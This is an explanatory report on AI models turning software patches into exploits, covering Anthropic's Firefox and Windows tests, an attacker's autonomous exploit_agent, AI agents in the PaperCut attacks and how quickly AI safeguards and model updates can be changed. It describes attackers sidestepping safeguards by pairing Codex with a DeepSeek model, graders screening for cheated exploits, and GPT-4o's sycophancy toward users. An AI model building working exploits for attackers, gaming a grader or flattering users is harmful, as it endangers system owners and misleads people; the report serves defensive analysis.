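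Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The fastest took about 12 minutes and the slowest about three hours, but 13 took 40 minutes or less. Opus 4.8 produced 11, and the older Opus 4.5 only two. The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. Each flaw was timed separately, so an attacker would have to work on all the patches at once to produce all 14 proofs of concept this quickly.

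When the three best models made 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. An attacker can still use a less reliable model, because anyone with both versions of the program can run the same check as the grader and discard the failures. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, three attempts give a 49% chance of at least one success and ten give 89%.

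The models then had three attempts to turn each working proof of concept into an exploit that could read the secret file. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

The fix for the first of these flaws was public for 18 days before Mozilla released it. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had a working exploit for nearly all of that time, but would first have had to pick out the fix from the day's other commits. The study skipped that step by giving the models the right change. Barth and colleagues' work on Firefox 3 suggests that an attacker could often find the fix, though the search adds time and some wasted attempts.

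### Twenty-one Windows flaws

For the second half, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Microsoft keeps this source code secret, so the models had to work from machine code. They had the old and new program files, Microsoft's public list of function names and addresses, and the advisory for each flaw. They also had the output of two standard tools, one that translates machine code into something closer to source code and one that lists the functions that changed. The reported times exclude the roughly two hours in total that it took to run those tools.

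The models tried their code on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, set up to crash immediately on any memory error. All 21 flaws could let an ordinary user gain more power over a machine. To test an exploit, the grader ran it from an account with few rights on a fresh copy of Windows, then checked whether it had gained the rights of SYSTEM, the account with full control. A language model also read each attempt to look for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports which account is in use.

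Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows. It produced the first proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 in less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. It also built eight exploits that gained full control, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced 13 crashes and no exploits.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
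| Firefox, proofs of concept (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows, proofs of concept (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, exploits | 8 | 0 |

The two models' results were much closer for causing crashes than for gaining control. In several attempts on Windows, Opus 4.8 could read and change memory of its choice and had located the kernel, which defeats address space layout randomisation. It still couldn't combine these into a complete attack. Critics of automatic exploit generation said in 2008 that a computer hadn't done this same step.

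Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of them, but these don't prove the ratings wrong, because causing a crash isn't the same as carrying out an attack. The model also gained full control through one of the flaws rated "unlikely", which is better evidence against the ratings. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do.

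### From the test to a real attack

An attacker would need more than these exploits. The Firefox tests ran only the browser's JavaScript engine. In the full browser, code that takes over the engine normally runs in a process with few permissions, so the attacker would need another flaw to reach the rest of the machine. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer. An attacker might be able to combine the two kinds of exploit, but the study didn't try this.

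The attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that writing the exploit was the step most limited by a shortage of experts. They turned off the models' safeguards, so their results measure what the models can do, and a criminal using Anthropic's normal service might get much less help.

The study supports the claim that a complete Windows exploit can cost about $2,000 in computing, which many criminals could afford. Its broader conclusion, that one person can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise, goes further than its results. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the eight Windows ones cost $15,700. More than half the flaws in each group produced no exploit. Anthropic's own specialists built the test environment,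 so the study doesn't show how well an amateur would do.

Anthropic was testing its own products, and it benefits if customers think they are unusually capable. Outsiders could not easily repeat the Mythos Preview tests at the time because Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public. The closest thing to an outside check is two sets of tests designed mainly by academics, though Anthropic ran them on its own models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

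ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests how well AI models turn patches into exploits. The models get a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes it. Brumley's 2008 paper drew complaints for calling crashes exploits. ExploitBench splits the work into 16 steps, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker likes, and scores each one automatically. Mythos Preview reached the last step for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did for two flaws using its own private set-up.

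This supports the Firefox results well, particularly because Lee and Brumley checked Anthropic's records of the tests. V8 also has a protection that keeps web page data in a separate area of memory, and the model had to break out of that area to reach the last step. But some of the flaws were old, and at least one, from 2023, already had public exploits that the models could have seen in training. For that flaw, Mythos Preview wrote a more reliable exploit than the known ones, using a method that Lee and another expert had considered but dismissed as too complex.

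The other set of tests, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller open-source projects. The models start with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so ExploitGym tests only the work that comes after patch diffing. With two hours for each flaw and some of the usual protections turned off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The 17% success rate is much lower than the rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps partly because of the time limit.

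In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Security researchers outside Anthropic have also begun to use AI to turn new patches into exploits. Miggo did this with a Drupal patch in 51 minutes. The security firm watchTowr says that comparing the code before and after a patch, or reading the wording of an advisory, is often enough to build an attack, "given enough tokens". Both firms sell protection against such attacks, but Miggo supported its claim with a working exploit.

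### exploit_agent

Google's security analysts reported that attackers' use of AI changed gradually during 2026. In May, they described the first known case of criminals using a model to develop a zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September, Google still hadn't seen attackers use a fully automatic system against real targets.

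Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a system called exploit_agent, which analysts found on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The system is connected to several language models, some run by outside companies and some on the attacker's own machines. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it, without anyone approving the steps.

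The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Other scripts installed webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely, and removed rival attackers' webshells. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and one described exploit_agent as a "pilot". The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

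Google didn't name the operator or the victims, or say how many victims there were. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the report doesn't link the stolen data to any particular exploit that the system wrote, so the operator could have got some or all of it by guessing passwords. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the group, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attacker had used models to break into organisations. She may have evidence that Google hasn't published. Google's published evidence supports the claim that somebody built such a system and used it against real websites, but gives little idea of how often it worked.

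Google also had a commercial interest, since its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, promotes a Google security service as the answer. But its explanation of why attackers would begin with patches is convincing, and it agrees with Dustin Childs's view of why they have less need for zero-days. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that a model working on a patched flaw can focus on a few sources, such as the two versions of the code and the release notes, but has to search much more widely to find a new flaw.

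### PaperCut before and after the patch

The attacks on PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage and charge for printing, left far more detailed records. They used two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server without logging in. There were at least two waves of attacks, one before the patch and one after, so Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* correctly calls this a zero-day in its headline, and TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* correctly describes a campaign that began four days after disclosure.

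| Date, with time in UTC where known | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Earliest attack seen by the security firm Huntress |
| 27 August | PaperCut warns its customers |
| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch, for versions 25 and 26 |
| 28 August, 12:08 | Patch for version 24 |
| 31 August, 14:44 | A second attacker starts work, using AI |
| 31 August, 18:39 | That attacker's first break-in |
| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch |
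| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins |
| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested release |

The attack of 26 August was therefore a zero-day. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a brief attack in which the intruder mostly tried to find out what kind of machine it was, and doesn't mention AI. Huntress saw a second customer attacked on 27 August. That customer's machine was running version 24, which had no patch until the next day.

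On 31 August, the security firm GreyNoise watched a probably Russian-speaking attacker download PaperCut's advisory and both versions of the program. The attacker's AI agents compared the versions, developed exploits and tried them on a practice network. They first broke into a real server, in Australia, just under four hours after the work started. The attacker's time-to-exploit, counted from the first patch, was about four days, but nearly all of that passed before the attacker began. An attacker who started on the day of the patch might have finished that evening.

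Once the mass attack began, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries, and nearly half of the victims were in education. They took over the whole network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker didn't follow up every break-in. At least one attempt failed because a Cloudflare firewall protected the server.

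The attacker ran OpenAI's Codex, a program for directing coding agents, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead of one of OpenAI's, so any safeguards built into OpenAI's models didn't apply. The lack of safeguards in Anthropic's study is therefore a weaker objection to its findings than it first appears, at least for easier flaws. The PaperCut flaws may have been among the easier ones, since exploiting them didn't require getting round the memory protections of a browser or a kernel.

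A person was still in charge of the agents, which stopped at one point to ask permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* also describes notes on the attacker's server that recorded the user interrupting a scan. Blackpoint thinks AI mainly saved labour and didn't produce a new kind of attack. One of the files grouped 291 failed targets by what had gone wrong. In 161 cases the attack reached its trigger but the expected output never appeared, and in another 60 it ran commands but couldn't create an administrator account. Sorting this many failures is tedious for a person, and it let the attacker retry each group with a different change.

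The agents also seem to have made mistakes. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers GreyNoise counted were in those countries, including one in China.

Defenders had very little time. PaperCut rushed its first patches, and PaperCut (2026) records that the third had to repair a login method and a database connection that had stopped working. An administrator who held out for the fully tested release would have waited until 10 September, eight days after the last break-in that GreyNoise saw. CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue on 31 August. Its new directive wasn't yet in force, but even the shortest deadline it sets, three days, would have ended on 3 September, a day after that break-in.

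Many PaperCut owners had no patch to install. Of the roughly 2,500 copies Huntress tracks, 47% were running version 23 or older, which PaperCut no longer patches. Those owners had to upgrade or cut the server off from the public internet. PaperCut had told everyone with an exposed server to block outside access immediately, which didn't require a patch.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen the same pattern in other attacks by AI agents. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes its finding that the weaknesses and tools are familiar, but attackers can now use them faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

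### Exploits that don't work

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed proofs of concept that didn't work soon appeared online. Google's analysts think language models probably wrote them. Security staff had to test or dismiss each one while also looking for signs of real attacks.

Not everyone with a chatbot can turn a patch into an attack. Models readily produce code that only looks like an exploit, and many people will publish it without running it. Anthropic's graders tested whether the exploits worked. The Firefox grader ran every result on both versions of the engine, and the Windows grader reran each result on a fresh machine. The PaperCut attacker ran similar tests on a practice network. An attacker who tests this way can discard a hundred failures and keep one success, so a large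 number of bad public exploits is weak evidence about what careful attackers have in private.

The nonworking exploits still harm defenders, who can lose hours on them when speed matters most. They also make published exploits a less reliable sign of danger. A count of all claimed proofs of concept would have included attack code from hundreds of sources for the PHP flaws, even though none of it worked.

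Another current weakness of attackers' AI tools is that they are easy to notice, because they send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, and predicts sophisticated attacks without human involvement within three to six months of its November report. The forecast comes from a company that sells defences, but Google's September report had already suggested that attackers were moving towards full automation, and two months later Google had an example.

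### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models before a patch exists. In July 2025, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers knew of and were about to use. SQLite's developers fixed it in time, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*. Another Google tool, CodeMender, writes patches automatically. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could use it before comparable models became common.

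Models can also help defenders after a patch. A company can build the exploit itself to check whether its servers are vulnerable and to test a firewall rule while it waits to install the patch. Researchers at Huntress and watchTowr studied PaperCut's first emergency patch in this way, and PaperCut used their work to strengthen the second, which it released less than a day later.

But each flaw that defenders find and fix produces another patch that attackers can compare with the old code. If Big Sleep finds a flaw that nobody else knew about, the fix makes people who install it safer but may put those who don't in more danger. Microsoft releases a thousand fixes a month, and attackers can use a model to work on many of them at once. The benefit of finding flaws first therefore depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

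Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of exploitable flaws as a more lasting solution. Developers could rewrite the most exposed parts of their programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the memory errors behind the Firefox and Windows exploits. They could also use protections in newer processors that block whole families of attack. These changes would take years for a program as large as Windows, and they wouldn't have stopped the attacks on PaperCut, which is written in Java. Java already prevents most memory errors, and PaperCut's flaws were in how it checked permissions and loaded code.

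## How long the window between fix and attack is

The time-to-exploit for PaperCut depends on which date is used. The first known attack came a day before the patch, and the attacker who used AI broke in four days after it. CISA added the flaws to its KEV catalogue the same day as that break-in. Security firms publish yearly figures based on each kind of date, and people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

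The figures also leave out the install delay, which you need to know to work out how long machines are in danger.

### What each firm counts

The best-known series of measurements comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant averages the number of days from each patch to the first known attack, including only flaws that it knows attackers have used.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Zero-days as a share of the flaws studied |
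|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives the first three averages, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the one for 2023. Kutscher (2026) announced the estimate for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*. The −1 for 2024 appears in second-hand reports but not in Kutscher's announcement.

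The security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. A few extreme cases hardly affect the median, since it is the middle value. But the listing date shows when CISA acted, which may be well after the first attack, as it was with PaperCut. The median would also fall if CISA simply listed flaws faster.

VulnCheck publishes a share instead of a time. It found that attackers had used 28.3% of the exploited flaws it studied by about the day of disclosure. This figure is often quoted, and some second-hand reports credit it to Mandiant, whose own data contain a far higher share of zero-days. *Zero-day exploits hit enterprises faster and harder*, a summary on the news site daily.dev, lists a similar figure, "nearly a third", among Google's statistics without giving its source.

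The firms disagree on how many flaws attackers use. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed flaws under attack in 2025 with severity scores of 7 or more out of 10, up from 71 a year earlier. Google counted only 127 exploited flaws of any severity for 2025. A fall from one firm's figure to another's may therefore only reflect that the firms counted different flaws.

The result also depends on the starting date. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's study of flaws from 2018 and 2019, found that patches arrived about nine days after disclosure on average. Counting from disclosure instead of the patch could shift the result by more than the whole change from −1 to −7 days.

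### An average below zero

Take ten invented flaws. Attackers use three of them 40 days before the patch and the other seven 7 days after it. The mean is

(3 × (−40) + 7 × 7) / 10 = −7.1 days,

which is almost exactly Mandiant's figure for 2025. The median is 7 days. An owner who installs every patch within six days is in time for seven of the ten flaws, which nobody would guess from the mean.

Kutscher takes the average of −7 to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may well be true, since zero-days made up 70% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2023. But the average alone doesn't show it, because a few very early attacks could produce the same figure.

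A negative average has to include zero-days, since by definition nobody attacks an n-day before its patch. The 2023 average also includes them. Google's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts 97 zero-days among the 138 flaws. For 2021–22 the count was 153 out of 246, and Mandiant's researchers said the zero-days had skewed the average. They described the mix as almost the same as in the previous edition, so the 44-day average presumably includes zero-days too. It is less clear whether the 63-day average does. Most of the 60 flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied were zero-days, but they didn't give a mean time-to-exploit.

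A few flaws can change these averages a lot. Seven of the flaws in the 2021–22 set still had no patch, so Mandiant counted their time only up to the end of the year. According to Duo, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32 if it hadn't. The 2018–19 sample includes flaws that attackers first used many years after the patch. In a sample of 60, a single flaw first attacked eight years after its patch adds 49 days to the average.

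Mandiant's average fell by half, but so did the share of n-days that attackers first used within a month of the patch, from about 16 of roughly 25 in 2018–19 to 29 of 93 in 2021–22. Mandiant's researchers acknowledged that n-day attacks might have become slightly slower.

The 2023 figures do suggest that attackers had sped up. They exploited nearly all of that year's n-days within six months, compared with about three-quarters of those from 2021–22. These shares are imprecise, because there were only 41 n-days in the later set and 25 in the earliest. But attackers clearly didn't get steadily faster at exploiting patches from 2018 onwards, even though the falling average seems to imply that they did.

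### Attacks that come to light late

All of these figures depend on somebody noticing an attack and working out when it happened. Metrick and colleagues warned that public reports often omit first-attack dates and that earlier attacks had probably gone unseen. Attackers also favour equipment such as routers and the devices that let staff connect from home, which are hard to watch because they usually can't run the monitoring software found on office computers. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. In such cases the record of the first break-in is gone by the time investigators arrive, so the true time-to-exploit is shorter than the recorded one.

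Another bias makes recent years look worse than they were. A study published soon after a flaw's disclosure can't include later attacks. Attackers first used 23 of the n-days from 2021–22 more than six months after disclosure. If Mandiant had done its count before any of those attacks, the average would have been 17 days or less instead of 32. Some of the drop in the latest averages may come from slow attacks missing from the data. A fair comparison would track every year's flaws for the same length of time after disclosure.

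Time-to-exploit also stops at the first attack anywhere, which may involve one carefully chosen victim. A North Korean group was using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017, months before its disclosure in early 2018. A Russian group began using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminals followed within about a month. The flaw counts as a zero-day with a large negative time-to-exploit, but most Flash users were at little risk from it until after the disclosure. The date when other attackers started using it is more useful to them, but none of the yearly averages include it.

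In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) think this later wave is also coming sooner. Among Chinese espionage groups, they see a shrinking gap between the disclosure of an n-day and its use by several groups, though they don't measure it. This suggests that the groups now share exploits faster. The paper counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number didn't rise overall in the years when Mandiant's average fell by 12 days.

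### More attacks on patched flaws in 2026

Google's most recent count, published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18, and zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

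Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days account for only slightly more than half of the increase. However, n-days more than doubled, a much faster proportional increase than that of zero-days.

TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that the researchers suggest AI may be the reason, but a count of exploited flaws can't show what tools the attackers used.

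Attackers can also quickly exploit flaws that AI finds for defenders. The AI agent Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google treats such cases as an early sign and doesn't yet call them a trend.

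August had 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average for the year. Google's researchers point out in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that monthly counts are so small that one vendor's releases or one attacker's campaign can change them noticeably. It would take several more months like August to show that zero-days are increasing sharply.

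News coverage has also misreported this study. Help Net Security wrote in November that exploits had nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google reported an increase of about 70% from the monthly average for 2025 to the monthly average for 2026.

A change in the mix of attacks could even raise Mandiant's next average. Zero-days count as negative numbers in that average, and they fell from about three-quarters of exploited flaws in 2025 to about three-fifths in 2026. Readers might then conclude that owners had more time to patch, even though attackers exploited more than twice as many patched flaws each month.

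### How long owners take to patch

The best recent figure for install delay comes from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the US telecoms company. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (scaveza, 2026) reports that the median time to patch was 43 days in the 2026 edition, up from 32 the year before. Tenable, which published the post, supplied some of Verizon's data and sells tools for finding unpatched machines. The post presents the figure alongside a sharp rise in the number of KEV flaws that organisations had to deal with, so the 43 days most likely covers only flaws in the KEV catalogue.

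Owners have the most reason to install these patches quickly. CISA's new directive allows agencies at most 14 days for a flaw in the catalogue, about a third of Verizon's median of 43 days.

Owners may have slowed down because they have more patches to install. A team that can handle ten urgent patches a month falls behind when it gets fifteen, even if it works as quickly as before. Verizon found that 31% of the breaches it studied began with an exploited vulnerability, more than with any other method. Mandiant found a similar share, 32%, in a separate set of intrusions it investigated.

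### WannaCry and Equifax

The WannaCry worm, one of the best-known attacks of 2017, used a Windows flaw that already had a patch. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, and the worm struck on 12 May, 59 days later. It encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the attackers demanded payment to unlock them. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and turn ambulances away.

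The time-to-exploit for the flaw WannaCry used depends on which event is counted, though it is often cited as an example of a slow one. The US National Security Agency had developed an exploit for the flaw and reportedly used it for years before the patch, so strictly speaking the flaw may have been a zero-day. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that exploit on 14 April, 31 days after the patch, and the worm's makers built on it. An ordinary company that installed the patch within eight weeks was still safe from the worm.

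Microsoft had stopped releasing public patches for Windows XP, so XP users had none for this flaw until after the outbreak had begun. Most of the infected machines, though, ran Windows 7, which already had a patch before the outbreak.

On 7 March 2017, the Apache project released a fix for a flaw in Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Attackers were using the flaw elsewhere within days, but they didn't breach the credit-reporting company Equifax until 13 May, 67 days after the fix. Equifax had told its staff to install urgent patches like this one within 48 hours, but they missed a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers got in through that site and stole personal data on about 147 million people before the company noticed them at the end of July.

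The Struts flaw had a time-to-exploit of almost zero, but Equifax still had more than two months in which the patch would have kept these attackers out. Its staff had a short deadline for patching, which didn't help because they didn't know the site was running the faulty software.

### Days of exposure

Time-to-exploit and install delay can be combined in a simple model. Suppose that half of the machines still without a patch install it every h days. After t days, the share without the patch is 2^(−t/h). If attacks start on day T and never stop, every later day adds that day's unpatched share to the average machine's exposure. Adding up all the days from T onwards gives

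average exposure = ∫ 2^(−t/h) dt, from t = T to infinity
= (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) days,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The second part, 2^(−T/h), is the share of machines that are still unpatched when attacks begin. The first part, h / ln 2, is how much longer those machines take to install the patch on average.

Verizon's median gives a half-life of h = 43 days for unpatched systems. In the 2009 browser study, Chrome's updater got the new version to 97% of users in 21 days, which fits h = 4.15 days.

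| First attack | Average exposure with h = 43 | Average exposure with h = 4.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days after the patch, like WannaCry | 24 days | Less than a minute |
| 5 days after the patch | 57 days | 2.6 days |
| The day of the patch | 62 days | 6.0 days |

With h = 43, about 39% of slow owners' machines are still unpatched on day 59. When attackers needed two months, automatic updates almost removed the danger, and even slow owners avoided more than half of it. Moving the first attack from day 59 to day 5 adds 33 days to the slow owners' exposure, and moving it from day 5 to the day of the patch adds only 5 more.

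Faster attacks on patched flaws can therefore add little to slow owners' exposure, but longer install delays can still add a lot. If attacks begin on the day of the patch, the increase in Verizon's median from 32 to 43 days raises average exposure from 46 days to 62. With T at zero, the formula reduces to h / ln 2, so once a patch is out, only faster installation shortens exposure in the model, and halving the install delay halves the exposure.

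For a zero-day, exposure also includes the days between the first attack and the patch's release. If attacks begin seven days before the patch, average exposure is 69 days for the slow owners and 13 for the fast ones, and installing patches faster can't shorten the first seven days.

The model's most serious omission is machines that never get the patch, such as the unmaintained ticket kiosk. If the 3% of Chrome users who lacked the new version after 21 days never got it, they alone would add 11 days to the average over a year, nearly twice the 6.0 days in the table. Real patching also doesn't follow a smooth curve. A company may install nothing for a week while it tests, then update most of its machines in one night.

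The comparison between the two columns also isn't entirely fair, because one covers flaws that organisations had to patch in all kinds of software, while the other covers a single browser in 2009, mostly on personal computers. So a hospital can't reach h = 4.15 for its scanners by copying Chrome's updater.

The 62 days are the period when a break-in is possible, but most machines will not be broken into during that time. The model treats every unpatched machine as equally exposed from day T, although early attackers may choose only a few targets and some machines are behind a firewall that stops the attack.

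### One flaw in 431

The model also assumes that an attack comes, but most flaws are never attacked. Google's researchers found known attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is somewhat inflated because some projects now assign CVE numbers automatically. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) mentions about 5,000 for the Linux kernel, with no zero-day attacks seen. Excluding them all would raise the share only to about 0.25%.

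The true share must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August. Even if it were ten times as high, about 98% of flaws would still go unused. The share also doesn't seem to be rising. VulnCheck's totals imply fewer than 50,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, so Google's 127 exploited flaws would be a little over 0.25% of that year's total. The number of flaws attackers use is growing at about the same rate as the number researchers find.

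A single flaw picked at random does not need to be patched immediately, because attackers will almost certainly never use it. But if a company gets 1,000 fixes in a month, and each has a one in 431 chance of closing a flaw that attackers will use, the company should expect two or three such flaws. If it skips all the fixes, there is about a 90% chance that it leaves at least one of these flaws open.

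If the company could tell which two or three mattered, it could install those at once and take its time over the rest. Google's risk ratings help somewhat. Google rated about 3% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 as high risk, and these included 75 of the 141 that attackers exploited. A company that patched only the high-risk flaws quickly would have covered about half of the exploited ones with a small fraction of the work, but it would have been slow to fix the other 66, which had lower ratings. In practice it would do worse, because Google may have raised some ratings after seeing attacks.

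Publicity is a poor guide to which flaws will be attacked. Help Net Security reports that, among flaws disclosed in 2023, 58% of those with media coverage and 72% of those with a public proof of concept or exploit had no known attacks. Still, 28% of the flaws with public attack code had known attacks, far above one in 431, so published code was a reason to pay attention to a flaw, at least before language models began producing hundreds of fakes.

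A KEV listing is the most reliable of these signals, but it comes after attacks have begun. By Rapid7's median, a company that waits for the listing gives attackers five days before it starts installing the patch. That delay may be acceptable for a machine deep inside an office network. If anyone on the internet can reach the machine, the company has to act on weaker evidence and accept that most of the patches it rushes to install will turn out not to have been urgent.

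Windows owners can't pick single fixes out of the monthly package, so these signals only help them decide which machines to update first. Google's researchers recommend setting priorities based on evidence about attacks and automating more of the patching. For machines that can safely restart overnight, automating is easier than setting priorities, because nobody has to guess which of the thousand fixes will matter.

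## How quickly AI safeguards can be changed

Verizon reported a median time to patch of 43 days. Chatbot users usually have nothing to install, and a changed safeguard applies from their next request. The install delay is therefore close to zero, so a jailbreak does almost all its harm before the fix is ready. In software terms, a jailbreak that people misuse is nearly always a zero-day. It becomes an n-day only if the fix is incomplete or some copies of the model don't receive it.

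### The layers and their update times

Banning an account is the narrowest response. It stops one user, who may open another account, but nobody else who knows the method. The developer can also edit the system prompt, a set of instructions it adds to every conversation. Neither step requires training the model.

A refusal classifier gives each exchange between user and model a score, and blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and can widen or narrow this "safety margin" from one model to the next. But if the classifier gives an attack a very low score, no sensible threshold will catch it, so the developer has to retrain the classifier on examples of the attack.

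Retraining the model itself is a bigger job, because it can change any of the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before releasing each new version of GPT-4o the company ran automatic tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks.

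That account also gives two of the times in the table. The others come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and, for the new biology rules, from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

| Change | Time the developer gives |
|---|---|
| Ban an account | No published time |
| Edit the system prompt | Same day |
| Move a classifier's threshold | No published time |
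| Retrain a classifier against a known attack | 30–40 minutes to create it, 1–2 hours to test it, sometimes days to deploy it |
| Rewrite a classifier's rules and retrain it | "Several weeks" |
| Go back to an earlier version of the model | About 24 hours |
| Retrain the model against a jailbreak | No published time |
| Develop a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports its classifier retraining times alongside an experiment, not a real incident. According to the same report, staff can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days. Training takes only forty minutes, so most of that time must go to the other steps: noticing the jailbreak, collecting examples of it, generating variants, testing for false positives and deploying the updated classifier.

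### Copies that change late or never

A company that builds a product on a model often requests a specific dated version so that the model's answers don't change without warning. The company keeps that version until it chooses to switch, but the model's developer can still change the classifiers around it. Anthropic lets some customers it has vetted use its models without the classifiers' restrictions, so improving the classifiers doesn't affect what those customers can do.

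Large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, and their copies may change later than the developer's own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to the company's own services on 1 July 2026 after a suspension. It gave no date for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible".

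The developer has no control over downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers and keep the old version indefinitely. The same would be true of stolen weights. Some of the models behind the exploit_agent system ran from downloaded weights.

### Withdrawing a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-documented reversal of a model update was a response to sycophancy, not a jailbreak. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release was complete by Friday. The new version was too agreeable, flattering people and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

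OpenAI took about three days, until Sunday, to recognise that the update had gone wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

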